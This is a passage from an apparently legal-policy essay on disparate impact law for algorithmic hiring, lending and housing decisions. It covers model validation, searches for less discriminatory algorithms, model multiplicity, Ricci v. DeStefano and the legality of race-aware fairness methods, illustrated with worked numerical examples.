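| Charles | Herbivore | 100 | 150 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 150 | 100 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 150 | 200 |

The correlation between score and performance is 0.45, higher than in the 200-employee example above. But the score cannot distinguish Amy from Charles, or Bert from Denise. It may only identify the carnivores, who perform better on average. Openly hiring only carnivores would be just as accurate, but it would be illegal.

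The fictional court therefore requires the department to explain why its model works. A running test is easy to explain, because faster officers catch more suspects. If the model used an officer's favourite song, the department would need evidence of a link to the job, such as proof that up-tempo music leads officers to exercise. The court would accept content or construct validation, which connects the score to the work, but not a purely statistical criterion study. The department could keep its model secret, but then it could not cite the model's accuracy in its defence.

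A good lawyer can invent a plausible explanation for almost any feature, so the rule would depend on how much evidence courts required. A simpler check is whether the score predicts performance among herbivores alone and among carnivores alone. The model in the table fails this check. Real models probably measure ability and detect group membership to some degree, which makes the result harder to interpret. *PopResume* (2026) offers a way to separate the two when testing résumé screeners. It divides a disparity into a part that runs through job-relevant factors, such as qualifications, and a part that runs through other features, which it calls redlining. This division depends on a judgment about which factors are job relevant.

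### A screener trained on managers' ratings

In an earlier example, a company's managers rated Black employees lower than white employees, although the two groups worked equally well. A model trained on postcode and last employer learned this pattern.

Suppose the company validates the model on its 1,000 employees. Of the 500 the model would select, 286 (57%) have good ratings from their managers, compared with 214 (43%) of the 500 it would reject. The validity coefficient is 0.14 and z is about 4.6, so the model easily passes a significance test. Suppose the company then measures output and finds that half the employees do good work, whatever their race, postcode or last employer. The validity coefficient is zero when the model is tested against output instead of ratings.

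Barocas and Selbst foresaw this result, and the company would win if the court accepted the ratings without question. The court has a reason to question them under *Albemarle*, which requires the employer to show that its ratings reflect the job. But the Court in that case objected to vague criteria and had no proof that the supervisors were biased. A company could meet that objection with a detailed rating form even if its managers were prejudiced. The plaintiffs would then do better to rely on the duty to check ratings for bias. The Uniform Guidelines kept that duty, but the EEOC proposes to rescind them.

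Under Kim's test, the company would have to prove that bias had not distorted its data, but the output figures show that it had. Grimmelmann and Westreich assumed a sound measure of performance, so they did not address biased ratings directly. Checking each group separately would still show that this model's selections do not predict good ratings. Among Black employees, 40% have good ratings whether or not the model would select them, and among white employees, 60% do.

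That check would miss other kinds of bias. For example, managers might mark down everyone who leaves at five o'clock, even though those employees get just as much done, and more women than men might leave then to collect their children. A model that learns this pattern will predict ratings among women and among men, for reasons anyone can understand. The employer could find that the ratings are wrong only by comparing them with how much work employees get done.

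Courts should examine what a model is trained to predict before they examine the model itself. If it predicts performance ratings, they should ask what evidence, apart from the ratings, shows that highly rated employees do better work. For a tool such as pymetrics', which looks for people who resemble selected employees, they should ask how the employer selected those employees. Some jobs, such as teaching or management, have no simple measure of output, and a carefully designed rating may be the best evidence available.

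Alcorn (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making in Employment*, also worries that claims of accuracy distort the business necessity defence. Alcorn would shift limited burdens of disclosure and validation to defendants once plaintiffs show a significant disparity. Employers already have to prove job-relatedness, so disclosure would probably make more difference than validation. Plaintiffs need it to see how the developers chose and measured the target.

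### Age, credit and housing

An employer can defend a predictive model most easily in age cases, because it does not have to prove business necessity. In *Smith v. City of Jackson*, a Mississippi city gave proportionately larger raises to police officers with less than five years' service. Most officers over 40 had served longer. The city said it wanted to make junior officers' pay more competitive, and the Supreme Court accepted this as a reasonable factor other than age.

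An employer whose model predicts sales from recent software qualifications could offer a similar explanation, even if the model rejects many older applicants. Mobley's age collective would face this defence if its claims against Workday reached that stage. But the factor must be something other than age. If a model uses graduation year only because it reveals applicants' ages, Grimmelmann and Westreich's argument is especially strong, because the statute itself distinguishes age from other factors.

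Lenders are also well placed to justify a disparity by prediction. They can defend it as necessary for a legitimate business goal, according to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), and predicting default is an obvious one. Default is a recorded event, so it is less open to prejudice than a manager's opinion, although lenders have such records only for people who received loans. *Incomprehensible Discrimination* describes 1997 guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The guidance treated a variable in a credit-scoring model as justified if it was statistically related to loan performance and also had an "understandable relationship" to the applicant's creditworthiness. Missed payments meet that standard, but liking curly fries would not, even if it predicted repayment.

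The defence in housing resembles the one in employment. Tenant-screening companies may have more trouble with it than lenders, because their scores often rely on records other than rent payments. An applicant's credit history may accurately predict missed card payments, but it is weaker evidence that a landlord will go unpaid, especially when the tenant has a housing voucher, as Mary Louis did.

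## When is there a less discriminatory algorithm?

A lender or employer can lose a disparate impact case even after proving that its score predicts something relevant. At the third step of the claim, the plaintiff can point to a less discriminatory alternative, one that meets the same need with a smaller unequal effect. Someone who challenges a written test has to find or write a better one. With a data-driven system, the alternative may be another version of the same model, and a developer can train thousands of versions from the same data.

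### How good must the alternative be?

Courts and agencies word the test differently. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), an article on unfair practices in algorithmic lending, lists versions that require an alternative to be "equally effective", "approximately equally effective", or able to "serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect". The *Wards Cove* version requires an alternative to work equally well after accounting for cost, but it is unclear whether that version survived the 1991 Act under Title VII.

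The Department of Housing and Urban Development has changed its position on the cost of alternatives. In 2020 it stressed that defendants did not have to accept "materially greater costs". In 2023 it said that an alternative does not fail simply because it costs somewhat more. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, read these statements and the case law to mean that firms do not have to bear significant costs but cannot reject an alternative merely because it costs something. It is still an open question whether the expense of looking for an alternative also counts.

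Under Title VII, the plaintiff must also show that the employer "refuses to adopt" the alternative, but the statute does not define refusal. On a narrow reading, an employer can refuse only an alternative it knows about, so an employer that never looked for one is safe from liability on this ground. On a broader reading, an employer refuses if it keeps its old practice after the plaintiff presents the alternative in court. The usual tests for credit and housing avoid this problem because they depend only on whether another practice could meet the defendant's need.

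Lawsuits over algorithms have done little to resolve these questions. Chien and colleagues describe a class action by homeowners who allege that State Farm's claims software subjected Black policyholders to greater scrutiny. The plaintiffs ask whether an equally valid way of processing claims would reduce the disparity, but the case was still pending in 2025. Allstate agreed to adopt a new pricing algorithm when it settled in 2007, but the settlement documents do not describe how it was developed.

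### Model multiplicity and the duty to search

Suppose two models each classify 900 of 1,000 past applicants correctly. They may be wrong about different people, so one may reject far more women than the other. Model multiplicity is the existence of many models that perform about equally well on a task but decide differently about individuals. Computer scientists also call it the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Multiplicity arises partly because training involves chance. The software may draw a random subset of the records and process them in a random order, so running the same program twice can produce two different models.

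*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke, Kim and colleagues, 2024) argues that firms should have a duty to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives before they use a model. It reasons that if many models perform equally well but differ in their disparities, then nearly every model with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative, so the disparity is usually avoidable. Plaintiffs are badly placed to find that alternative because the developer has the data and the computers. A rule that holds firms liable only for rejecting alternatives they considered gives them a reason not to look.

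The argument about incentives is strong. The claim that alternatives nearly always exist is less informative than it sounds, because an alternative that narrows a gap by a tenth of a percentage point would count. Sceptics also object that a search has no natural end. Hays and colleagues quote a 2022 complaint on a financial services blog that nobody had proposed any limits on the search.

The duty also fits awkwardly with Title VII, which puts the burden at the third step on the plaintiff. A court could reach a similar result at the second step, where the employer has the burden, by holding that a disparity is not a business necessity if a modest search would have removed it. That argument would fail if courts accepted the Office of Legal Counsel's view that a rational business purpose is enough.

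### Two credit models

Suppose a lender has 8,000 white and 2,000 Black applicants and is comparing its current model with an alternative. Under either model, 5% of approved borrowers default. The lender earns $600 on each repaid loan and loses $6,000 on each default, so its average profit is 0.95 × $600 − 0.05 × $6,000 = $270 per loan.

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 4,800 (60%) | 4,720 (59%) |
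| Black applicants approved | 840 (42%) | 960 (48%) |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Profit | $1,522,800 | $1,533,600 |

On these figures, the alternative is better for the plaintiff's purposes. It raises the ratio above four-fifths and earns the lender $10,800 more, because it approves 40 more people in total.

Equal default rates do not guarantee equal profits, though. If the borrowers chosen by the alternative take slightly smaller loans, the average profit per loan might be $260. Total profit would then be $1,476,800, about 3% less than the current model earns. The lender would give up $46,000 to approve 120 more Black applicants, or about $383 each. Under the *Wards Cove* version of the test, the plaintiff would probably lose. Under the housing department's 2023 position, the lost profit would not decide the case by itself, and under its 2020 position the parties would argue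 about whether 3% is material. Development costs raise the same issue. Suppose profit stayed at $270 per loan but the alternative cost $50,000 to build and check. With one such batch of applicants a year, the extra profit would take nearly five years to cover that cost.

Suppose the lender compared the models on only 500 past applicants, 100 of them Black. The approval rates are the same as before, so the alternative approves 48 Black applicants instead of 42. Perhaps it accepts ten whom the current model rejects, and rejects four whom the current model accepts. If both models approved Black applicants at the same rate in the long run, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time. With ten times as many applicants and a split of 100 to 40, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

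The default rate is even less certain. The alternative approves 284 of the 500 applicants, and about 14 of those approved default, a rate of 5% with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. If the true rate were 6%, the profit per loan would be $204, about a quarter less, and this test could not detect the difference. A test on 50,000 applicants would reduce the margin to about 0.25 points.

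Even a large data set lacks repayment records for people the lender turned down, including many of the Black applicants whom only the alternative algorithm would approve. The lender could lend to a random sample of these applicants, which might be expensive, or look for evidence of how they repaid other lenders.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) presents a statistical test for whether an alternative exists when data are limited. It defines an alternative strictly, as a model that is at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects. The test starts from the hypothesis that no such model exists and rejects it only if the data provide strong enough evidence against it. With 500 applicants, a plaintiff could easily fail this test even if an alternative existed, so failing it would not prove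 that the lender's model was the best available.

### Ways to search

The oldest method is to drop one feature at a time. The developer removes a feature, retrains the model, records its performance and disparity, then puts the feature back and moves on to the next. The developer keeps whichever version reduces the disparity enough without performing much worse. This works poorly when features overlap. In the earlier example, postcode and last employer overlapped, so dropping either one alone left most of the disparity.

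A developer can also use model multiplicity by retraining the model many times with different random draws or settings, discarding every version that performs too poorly, and picking the remaining version with the smallest disparity. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls searching within one type of model a vertical search, and proposes a horizontal search across types as well. For example, a mortgage lender might compare a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, with a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

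Retraining leaves the result to chance, whereas a fairness penalty pushes the model towards a smaller gap. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. The developer adds the disparity to it:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × gap in selection rates

When λ is zero, the gap does not affect training. Raising λ puts more weight on shrinking the gap, even if predictions get worse. The developer needs data on the protected trait to calculate the gap during training, even if the finished model does not use that trait as an input.

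Repeating this for many values of λ traces the frontier, the set of models for which reducing disparity means losing performance. The lender above might find that a small penalty cuts the gap from 18 percentage points to 11 with no change in the default rate. A larger penalty might cut the gap to 6 points with a default rate of 5.4%, and a still larger one to 1 point with a rate of 6.5%. The current model is then off the frontier, because the lender could narrow the gap by 7 points without raising the default rate. Further reductions cost money, and the court would have to decide how much cost the law requires the lender to bear.

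None of these methods proves that a better model doesn't exist. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun showed in 2024 how to get such a proof for simple kinds of model. They wrote the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, as Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*. The program looks for the model with the smallest difference in error rates between groups that still meets a performance target. This approach suits a scorecard that gives applicants whole numbers of points for income and missed payments. The software can rule out large sets of scorecards at once by calculating that none could beat the best one found so far. If it rules out all the rest, the lender has the least discriminatory scorecard of that kind for its data. The method becomes too slow for large models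 and does not suit inputs such as free text or video.

### Gains that disappear on new data

After the fact, anyone with the lender's test data could write an alternative that uses the current model but also approves six named Black applicants who turned out to repay. On those data, the rule is more accurate and less discriminatory than the current model, but it is no better for next year's applicants. Almost any imperfect model has an alternative of this kind.

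Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that no purely quantitative definition is enough, and that courts must also consider what was reasonable. An alternative algorithm may be less discriminatory only on the data used to find it, so a fair comparison needs records that were not used in the search.

Ordinary searches can mislead in a milder way. Suppose a lender trains 20 models that would each approve 42% of Black applicants in the long run, and tests each on a different sample of 100 Black applicants. On average, the model with the highest approval rate in testing will approve about 51% of its sample, which is better than the genuine alternative's 48%. The lender would discover its mistake when it tested that model on new applicants. With samples of 10,000, the highest rate would be only about 43%.

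Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas also proved that finding the least discriminatory model at a given level of performance is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. This result has limited value as a defence because it concerns the hardest cases and the best possible model, while a plaintiff needs only a better model than the defendant's.

Differences between groups also limit how much a model can reduce disparity without losing accuracy. If 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants would repay, a perfectly accurate model approves exactly those people, and the ratio of Black to white approval rates is 0.70. Any model with a higher ratio must either reject people who would repay or approve people who would not. Real models are far from perfect, so there is usually some room to reduce the disparity, but it shrinks as predictions get better.

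### When can a firm stop?

Hays and colleagues respond to the complaint that a search could go on for ever. Their method applies to a firm that repeatedly retrains by a fixed procedure and chooses, from the models that meet its business needs, the one with the smallest gap in selection rates. The firm compares the cost of training one more model with the improvement it expects. If a model costs $10 to train and the firm values a one-point reduction in the gap at $100, it should stop when the expected improvement falls below 0.1 points.

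The expected improvement is the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The firm knows neither number, so the method uses upper limits. The next model cannot reduce the gap below zero, so the improvement cannot exceed the current best gap. After t models, the limit on the chance of improvement is

p = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

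where δ is the risk of error the firm accepts, such as 5%. After 101 models, p is 7.3%. If the best gap so far is 11 points, the expected improvement from another model is at most 0.073 × 11, or 0.8 of a point. After 1,001 models the limit is 0.11 of a point, and after about 1,100 it falls below 0.1, so the firm can stop. Hays and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected improvement really is below the firm's threshold at that point. The guarantee holds even though the firm looks at its results as it goes along. When the firm measures gaps on limited data, it also requires an assumption about luck, which is that luck flatters the best-looking model at least as much late in the search as early on.

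They tested the method on three public data sets, covering income, employment in Alabama and mortgages in New York, and compared white people with everyone else. For each data set they drew samples of 3,000 records and trained 5,000 models of each of three types, then repeated the process 45 times. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent on average, and in several cases this point came before the tenth model. The method generally stopped tens of models later than a firm with perfect information would have, and later still on the mortgage data. Each model cost about $0.00004 to train, so the extra models added almost nothing to the total cost.

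Commercial lenders may see less benefit, because they often train on hundreds of thousands of records or more. Hays and colleagues expect models trained on that much data to differ less from one another and cost more.

A court could easily misread such a certificate. It covers only more retraining by the same procedure, so a lender could get one without trying to remove a feature that causes most of the gap. The firm also chooses how much it values a smaller gap. If the lender above valued a point at $10 instead of $100, it could stop after about 80 models with an equally valid certificate. Hays and colleagues point out that a court can estimate from the decision to stop how little the firm must have valued a smaller gap. This may be the method's most useful feature for plaintiffs.

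### Finding an alternative from outside

Plaintiffs usually lack the developer's data and computing power, and developers often treat the model and its training data as trade secrets. Cen and colleagues propose that a plaintiff should only have to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists, not build one. If the frontier for models of the defendant's size lies well below the defendant's model, the defendant could have done better.

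Tracing that frontier directly would mean training many large models. Cen and colleagues instead derived a formula for it, which they use as a scaling law, a rule for predicting how large models behave from small ones. In simplified form it is

lowest loss at gap Δ ≤ B + h(Δ)

The function h gives the shape of the frontier and does not depend on the size of the model. Only B does, and it falls as the model's size, N, and the number of training records, D, increase, roughly in line with 1/N^α + 1/D^β. A larger model therefore moves the whole curve down without changing its shape. The plaintiff would proceed as follows:

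1. Obtain test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of N and D for the defendant's model.
2. Train small models with different fairness penalties and trace their frontier, if possible for several sizes of model.
3. Fit the formula's seven constants to these results, which takes at least seven models.
4. Insert the defendant's N and D, and measure how far its model is from the predicted frontier.

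If the defendant's model had a gap of 18 points and the predicted frontier had a gap of 11 points at the same loss, the plaintiff would argue that the defendant could have removed 7 points of disparity without predicting worse.

The proof assumes that group membership is unrelated to the other features, which is false for data such as postcodes. It also assumes that membership shifts everyone's odds of the outcome by the same factor, and that the best models fit both groups symmetrically. Cen and colleagues dropped the first assumption in their experiments, which used 10,000 artificial records with 20 features, and the formula still matched the observed frontiers fairly well as they increased the model's size. They did not vary the number of records or try real hiring or lending data.

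Several sets of constants fitted the same results. This would be a problem at trial, because one expert could choose a curve that puts the defendant's model far from the frontier and another could choose one that puts it close. Cen and colleagues describe their approach as conservative, since small searches tend to miss the best models. But they also suggest choosing a curve that lies entirely below the observed points, which makes an alternative look more likely. They acknowledge that courts may not accept such a prediction as proof, but think it could support a request for access to the model and its data. That is probably its best use for now, because plaintiffs such as those in Mobley's case, who could not obtain Workday's bias-testing data, need a way to persuade a judge that further disclosure would be worthwhile.

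### How lenders search

Lenders have been looking for alternatives for longer than most firms, because bank examiners expected it. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators about how lenders do this. Every interviewee from a lender covered by fair lending law described a team responsible for compliance, and almost all believed they had to test for discrimination, but practice otherwise varied widely.

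Most relied on dropping one feature at a time, although several engineers considered this useless for modern models. A few described training thousands of candidates and choosing the fairest among those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. Others accepted no loss of performance. One vendor described modellers who would reject an alternative because it scored 0.49, compared with the current model's 0.50, on a measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers. Two interviewees found this inconsistent, and one pointed out that lenders may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or even 5% over time before retraining it.

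*Algorithmic UDAP* reports similar thresholds. Some lenders consider an alternative if its performance is within one or two percentage points of the current model's. Others consider it if it falls within the current model's margin of error or beats the version they used before. These rules can lead to different decisions about the same model. The alternative that earned $260 per loan has the same default rate as the current model but 3% less profit, so it may pass if the lender measures defaults and fail if it measures profit. Under the margin-of-error rule, an alternative with a 6% default rate would pass if tested on 500 applicants but fail if tested on 50,000, because the rule allows a larger performance gap when the lender has less test data.

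Business executives, rather than the fair lending team, usually decide whether an alternative is good enough. At some lenders, the people who build a model may not see data on race or even the results of disparity tests. One engineer said modellers would hear only that they had to change the model, not what was wrong with it. Lenders keep this separation because they fear that using race while building a model is itself unlawful.

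Interviewees said regulators' examinations motivated searches for less discriminatory alternatives or algorithms (LDAs) more than lawsuits did. But the searches were not always serious. One engineer said many institutions want "a credible performance of doing the LDA search." A lawyer said their firm often did not test ordinary credit models at all, because it was confident it could justify them.

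Black, Bogen and colleagues recruited interviewees partly through their own contacts and did not speak to anyone from a smaller lender or a state regulator. Some participants may have made their employers sound more diligent than they were, although many were strikingly critical. The study cannot show how much disparity the searches removed, because it collected descriptions of practice and not model results. It also describes a period before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau cut back its rules on disparate impact. If interviewees were right about why lenders searched for less discriminatory algorithms, lenders are probably searching less now.

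### When lost accuracy is not a loss

All these methods treat lower measured performance as a drawback. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) disputes this for COMPAS, a tool that American courts and parole boards use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. Criminal sentencing lies outside the disparate impact statutes discussed here, but the argument is relevant to what "equally effective" should mean.

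One study used data on COMPAS scores published by the news organisation ProPublica. With three methods for comparing otherwise similar people, it estimated that Black people received risk scores 12% to 19% higher than people who were not Black. The study then trained a series of models on the data with increasingly strong fairness constraints. The model that gave Black people and others low-risk ratings at nearly equal rates was 31% less accurate for Black people than the unconstrained model, and 4.5% less accurate for everyone else.

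The article next compares the predictions with records of rearrest over two years, in a data set of 6,216 observations. Among Black people, one kind of error fell from 63 cases to 2, while the other rose from 107 to 250. The article defines false positives and false negatives in contradictory ways, but its argument makes sense only if the errors that increased were people rated low risk who were later rearrested.

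Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that these figures measure the wrong thing. Courts want to know who will commit a violent crime, but the records show who was arrested for any offence. Police arrest Black people for marijuana possession at about twice the rate they arrest white people, for example, although the two groups use it illegally at similar rates. A model that predicts arrests less accurately may therefore predict crime just as well or better.

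Critics of such constraints, including Corbett-Davies and colleagues in 2017, argue that more Black defendants have high scores partly because more of them have prior arrests, which help predict reoffending. Equalising the ratings, they argue, would therefore release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai answer that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. This weakens their own conclusion as much as their critics', because without such data nobody can tell whether equal ratings would correct the bias in arrests or go too far, which they concede is possible. They also cite model multiplicity, but their own models showed a marked trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Their case therefore depends on how biased the arrest records are.

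They see the same pattern in a mortgage study that Khern-am-nuai co-wrote, in which a fairness constraint cut the gap in approval rates from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points. Overall accuracy fell by about 3 points, and accuracy for Black applicants fell by about 15. But the model predicted whether lenders had approved each application, so its "errors" were disagreements with past decisions. These errors don't measure how many of the newly approved borrowers would have defaulted.

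The argument is more convincing when there is an independent measure of what the decision requires. The model in the earlier example, trained on managers' biased ratings, selects more people with high ratings than a random draw would, but no more people who do good work. An employer could not fairly reject an alternative for failing to reproduce its managers' prejudice. A lender that predicts default has a better reason to reject a less accurate alternative, because a missed payment costs it money whoever the borrower is.

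## May a designer use race or sex to reduce a disparity?

To look for a less discriminatory model, a developer must know or estimate which group past applicants belonged to. Some lenders still hide that information from the people who build their models, because they fear that using it would be disparate treatment. In the earlier example, the lender's alternative model approves 120 more Black applicants and 80 fewer white applicants than its current model. If the lender switches because of those figures, a white applicant who loses a loan might accuse it of acting on race. The leading case on this conflict is an employment case about a fire department.

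### The New Haven promotion exams

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consulting firm $100,000 to write the exams. The consultants interviewed officers and rode along with them to study the jobs. They included extra minority firefighters in this research so that the exams would not unintentionally favour white candidates. Each three-person panel for the oral exam had two minority assessors.

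| Exam | Group | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | White | 43 | 25 | 58% |
| Lieutenant | Black | 19 | 6 | 32% |
| Lieutenant | Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| Captain | White | 25 | 16 | 64% |
| Captain | Black | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Captain | Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 38% |

The city had to fill each vacancy from the top three scorers on the list. With eight lieutenant and seven captain posts open, 17 white candidates, two Hispanic candidates and no Black candidates were eligible for immediate promotion. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it did not. The civil service board split two to two, so the results never took effect. White and Hispanic candidates who had done well then sued. One of them, Frank Ricci, has dyslexia and had spent more than $1,000 to buy study materials and pay a neighbour to read them onto tape.

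The firefighters won 5–4 in the Supreme Court in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). Justice Kennedy reasoned that the city had rejected the test results because the highest scorers were white. That was disparate treatment, however good the city's motive, unless the city had a lawful justification. The firefighters argued that avoiding disparate impact could never be a justification, or at least that the employer must actually have violated disparate impact law. The city argued that a good-faith belief was enough. The Court adopted a middle standard from constitutional cases, under which an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would be liable for disparate impact if it did not act.

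New Haven did not have a strong basis in evidence that it would lose a disparate impact suit. The minority pass rates were between 34 and 59 percent of the white rates, far below the four-fifths threshold, and nobody disputed that this made a prima facie case. But the city would have lost only if the exams were not job related or if it had refused an equally valid alternative. One witness had suggested weighting the written and oral parts differently, which would have let the city consider Black candidates for the open posts, but the city had no evidence that this weighting was equally valid.

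This standard is awkward for an employer whose model predicts performance well but has an unequal effect, because the easier the model is to defend, the weaker the employer's reason for abandoning it on grounds of race. An employer that has found an equally accurate model with a smaller gap is in a better position, because a plaintiff would need to show such an alternative at the third step of a disparate impact claim.

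*Ricci* also has a limit that matters to developers. The Court did not object to the consultants' attention to race, and it said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design one that offers everyone a fair opportunity regardless of race. It objected to New Haven changing the rules after candidates had studied for the exams and the city had seen who passed.

### The ban on adjusting scores

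A designer cannot add points to one group's scores on an employment test. Section 703(l) of Title VII, which Congress added in 1991, forbids employers from changing candidates' test results, or using different pass marks, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

*Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) traces the ban to the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the Labor Department used to refer people to jobs. The department expected the raw scores to have a disparate impact, so it converted them into percentiles within each racial group. A raw score of 300 might put a white candidate at the 45th percentile and a Black candidate at the 83rd. The ban on this practice applies even to an employer with a lawful affirmative action plan. Courts have been more lenient about physical tests. In 2016, a federal appeals court allowed a standard of 30 push-ups for men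 and 14 for women because it considered the two equally demanding.

It is unclear whether the ban covers predictive models. Bent argues that it does not, because Congress wrote "employment related tests" in the ban and the broader term "employment practice" in the section on disparate impact. The debates in Congress were also about ability tests. On Bent's reading, an employer with a valid affirmative action plan could set the minimum school grade average for an interview at 3.0 for white applicants and 2.75 for minority applicants.

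Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) is more cautious. A model might fall outside the ban if it relies on historical data, such as the contents of a résumé, rather than on how applicants perform set tasks. Under that test, the ban would probably cover pymetrics' games but not a résumé screener. An employer would be unwise to rely on this distinction, since raising a résumé score because of race still exposes it to an ordinary disparate treatment claim. The ban applies only to hiring and promotion, not to lending.

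### From measurement to separate cutoffs

The lender could use race at several points, and the legal risk generally grows the more directly race affects the decision on an individual application. Most of the relevant cases concern employment or government programmes, so a court would have to decide how far they apply to credit.

Measuring outcomes carries the least risk. The lender needs data on race to discover the gap in its approval rates. Kim points out that organisations routinely collect such data and that collecting it is not discrimination. In a 2007 case about school assignments, Justice Kennedy listed tracking performance by race among the steps unlikely to require special constitutional justification. The lender's main difficulty is getting the data. Outside mortgages, credit law generally stops it from asking applicants their race, so it would have to estimate it.

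The lender could also use race to choose among models. Suppose it trains 1,000 models without race, discards those that earn too little, and picks the one with the smallest racial gap in approval rates. Race affects which model the lender adopts, but the model gives two applicants with the same records the same result. The design passage in *Ricci* supports this approach. So does *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013), in which a white man lost a promotion after the city replaced its exam. The federal appeals court in New York held that even if the city partly wanted more racially balanced results, adopting a new test was not the kind of race-based action that *Ricci* condemned. Kim found no decision that applied this reasoning to an algorithm.

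Changing the target variable is similar. Kim describes a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of software that selected patients for extra medical care. The software used predicted spending to measure need. Black patients received less care than equally sick white patients, so at any given score they were sicker. When the researchers predicted chronic illness instead, the disparity shrank substantially and the model still predicted well. Kim considers such a change clearly lawful because it does not base decisions about individuals on race.

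Weighting the training data uses the race of each person in it. The lender in the example has 8,000 white applicants and 2,000 Black applicants. If its past borrowers have the same proportions, it could count each Black borrower's record four times, so that errors about the two groups matter equally in training. Kim treats such rebalancing as lawful, along with collecting more data on a neglected group or removing supervisors' ratings that are biased against Black employees, because white applicants have no right to a model that gives them an unfair advantage.

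A developer can also alter the recorded outcomes, which computer scientists call "massaging". If managers gave Black employees low ratings for good work, correcting those ratings makes the data more accurate. But if a lender relabelled real defaults as repayments until the approval rates matched, it would be sacrificing accuracy to reach a racial result. That is much harder to defend, although neither Kim nor Bent cites a case on it.

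When a designer uses the trait as an input, the finished model receives each applicant's race or sex. It could then treat gaps in employment differently for men and women, as in the earlier example. But Coots and colleagues concluded that a lender would break fair lending law by doing this. In employment, too, many writers assume that any use of a protected trait at this stage is disparate treatment. Kim disputes this but does not point to a decision that approves the practice.

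Separate cutoffs carry the greatest risk. Suppose the lender requires a score of 70 from white applicants and 66 from Black applicants. If a white applicant and a Black applicant both score 68, only the Black applicant gets a loan, solely because of race. An employer that used such cutoffs on a test would violate section 703(l). Kim expects courts to object, even outside employment, to rules that use race to produce fixed proportions, including a rule that selects the same percentage of each group.

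### Training with race, deciding without it

A fairness penalty falls between these uses, because race affects the training but the finished model does not use it as an input. Computer scientists call such methods disparate learning processes, and several vendors of hiring software advertise them, probably to show that they comply with the law.

Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley criticised these methods in their 2018 paper *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?*, which Kim and Bent both discuss. If other features reveal race, a model trained to equalise outcomes can use those features to favour one group. It may then treat people differently because of details irrelevant to the decision.

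Suppose 1,400 of the lender's 2,000 Black applicants and 800 of its 8,000 white applicants live in the East. Under the penalty, a model that does not take race as an input raises scores in the East and lowers them slightly elsewhere. For both groups, approval rates rise by 9 percentage points in the East and fall by 1 point elsewhere.

| | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
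| Change in the East | +126 | +72 |
| Change elsewhere | −6 | −72 |
| Total change | +120 | 0 |

The lender approves 120 more Black applicants, but it also turns down 78 people, six of them Black, because of where they live. If it used race openly, it could approve the 120 most creditworthy Black applicants it now rejects, wherever they live, and leave everyone else's result unchanged. This is why Lipton and colleagues concluded that open use gives a better trade-off between accuracy and equal outcomes. However, open use also most plainly looks like disparate treatment.

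Later work by Chien and colleagues qualifies that conclusion. They observe that research on fairness, including this paper, often equates disparate treatment with using a protected variable. The legal test is more complicated, so proving mathematically that a model treats people differently through proxies does not settle whether the lender discriminated. According to work on model multiplicity, a developer can also sometimes narrow a gap by choosing among models trained without any penalty.

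The comparison also depends on the recorded outcome being correct. If it is biased, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue about arrest records, a penalty that seems to reduce accuracy may not make predictions of actual behaviour any worse. Using race or sex openly does not always help the disadvantaged group. In the credit model of Coots and colleagues, using race raised the estimated risk of Black borrowers.

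Kim considers the legality of automated penalties quite uncertain. A developer is in a stronger position if it can explain why it removed or discounted a feature, for example because the data were unreliable, than if its software simply adjusts the model until the groups have equal results. On that view, the lender would do better to investigate why postcode affects its scores than to rely on a penalty to set how the model uses it.

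### When is awareness discrimination?

Bent and Kim both want the law to allow some race-aware design, but they disagree about where the legal analysis should begin. Bent thinks a race-aware fairness constraint is disparate treatment unless the employer can justify it. A person told the software to take account of race, which establishes intent. To prove causation, a rejected applicant could have an expert remove the constraint, rerun the program and see whether the result changes.

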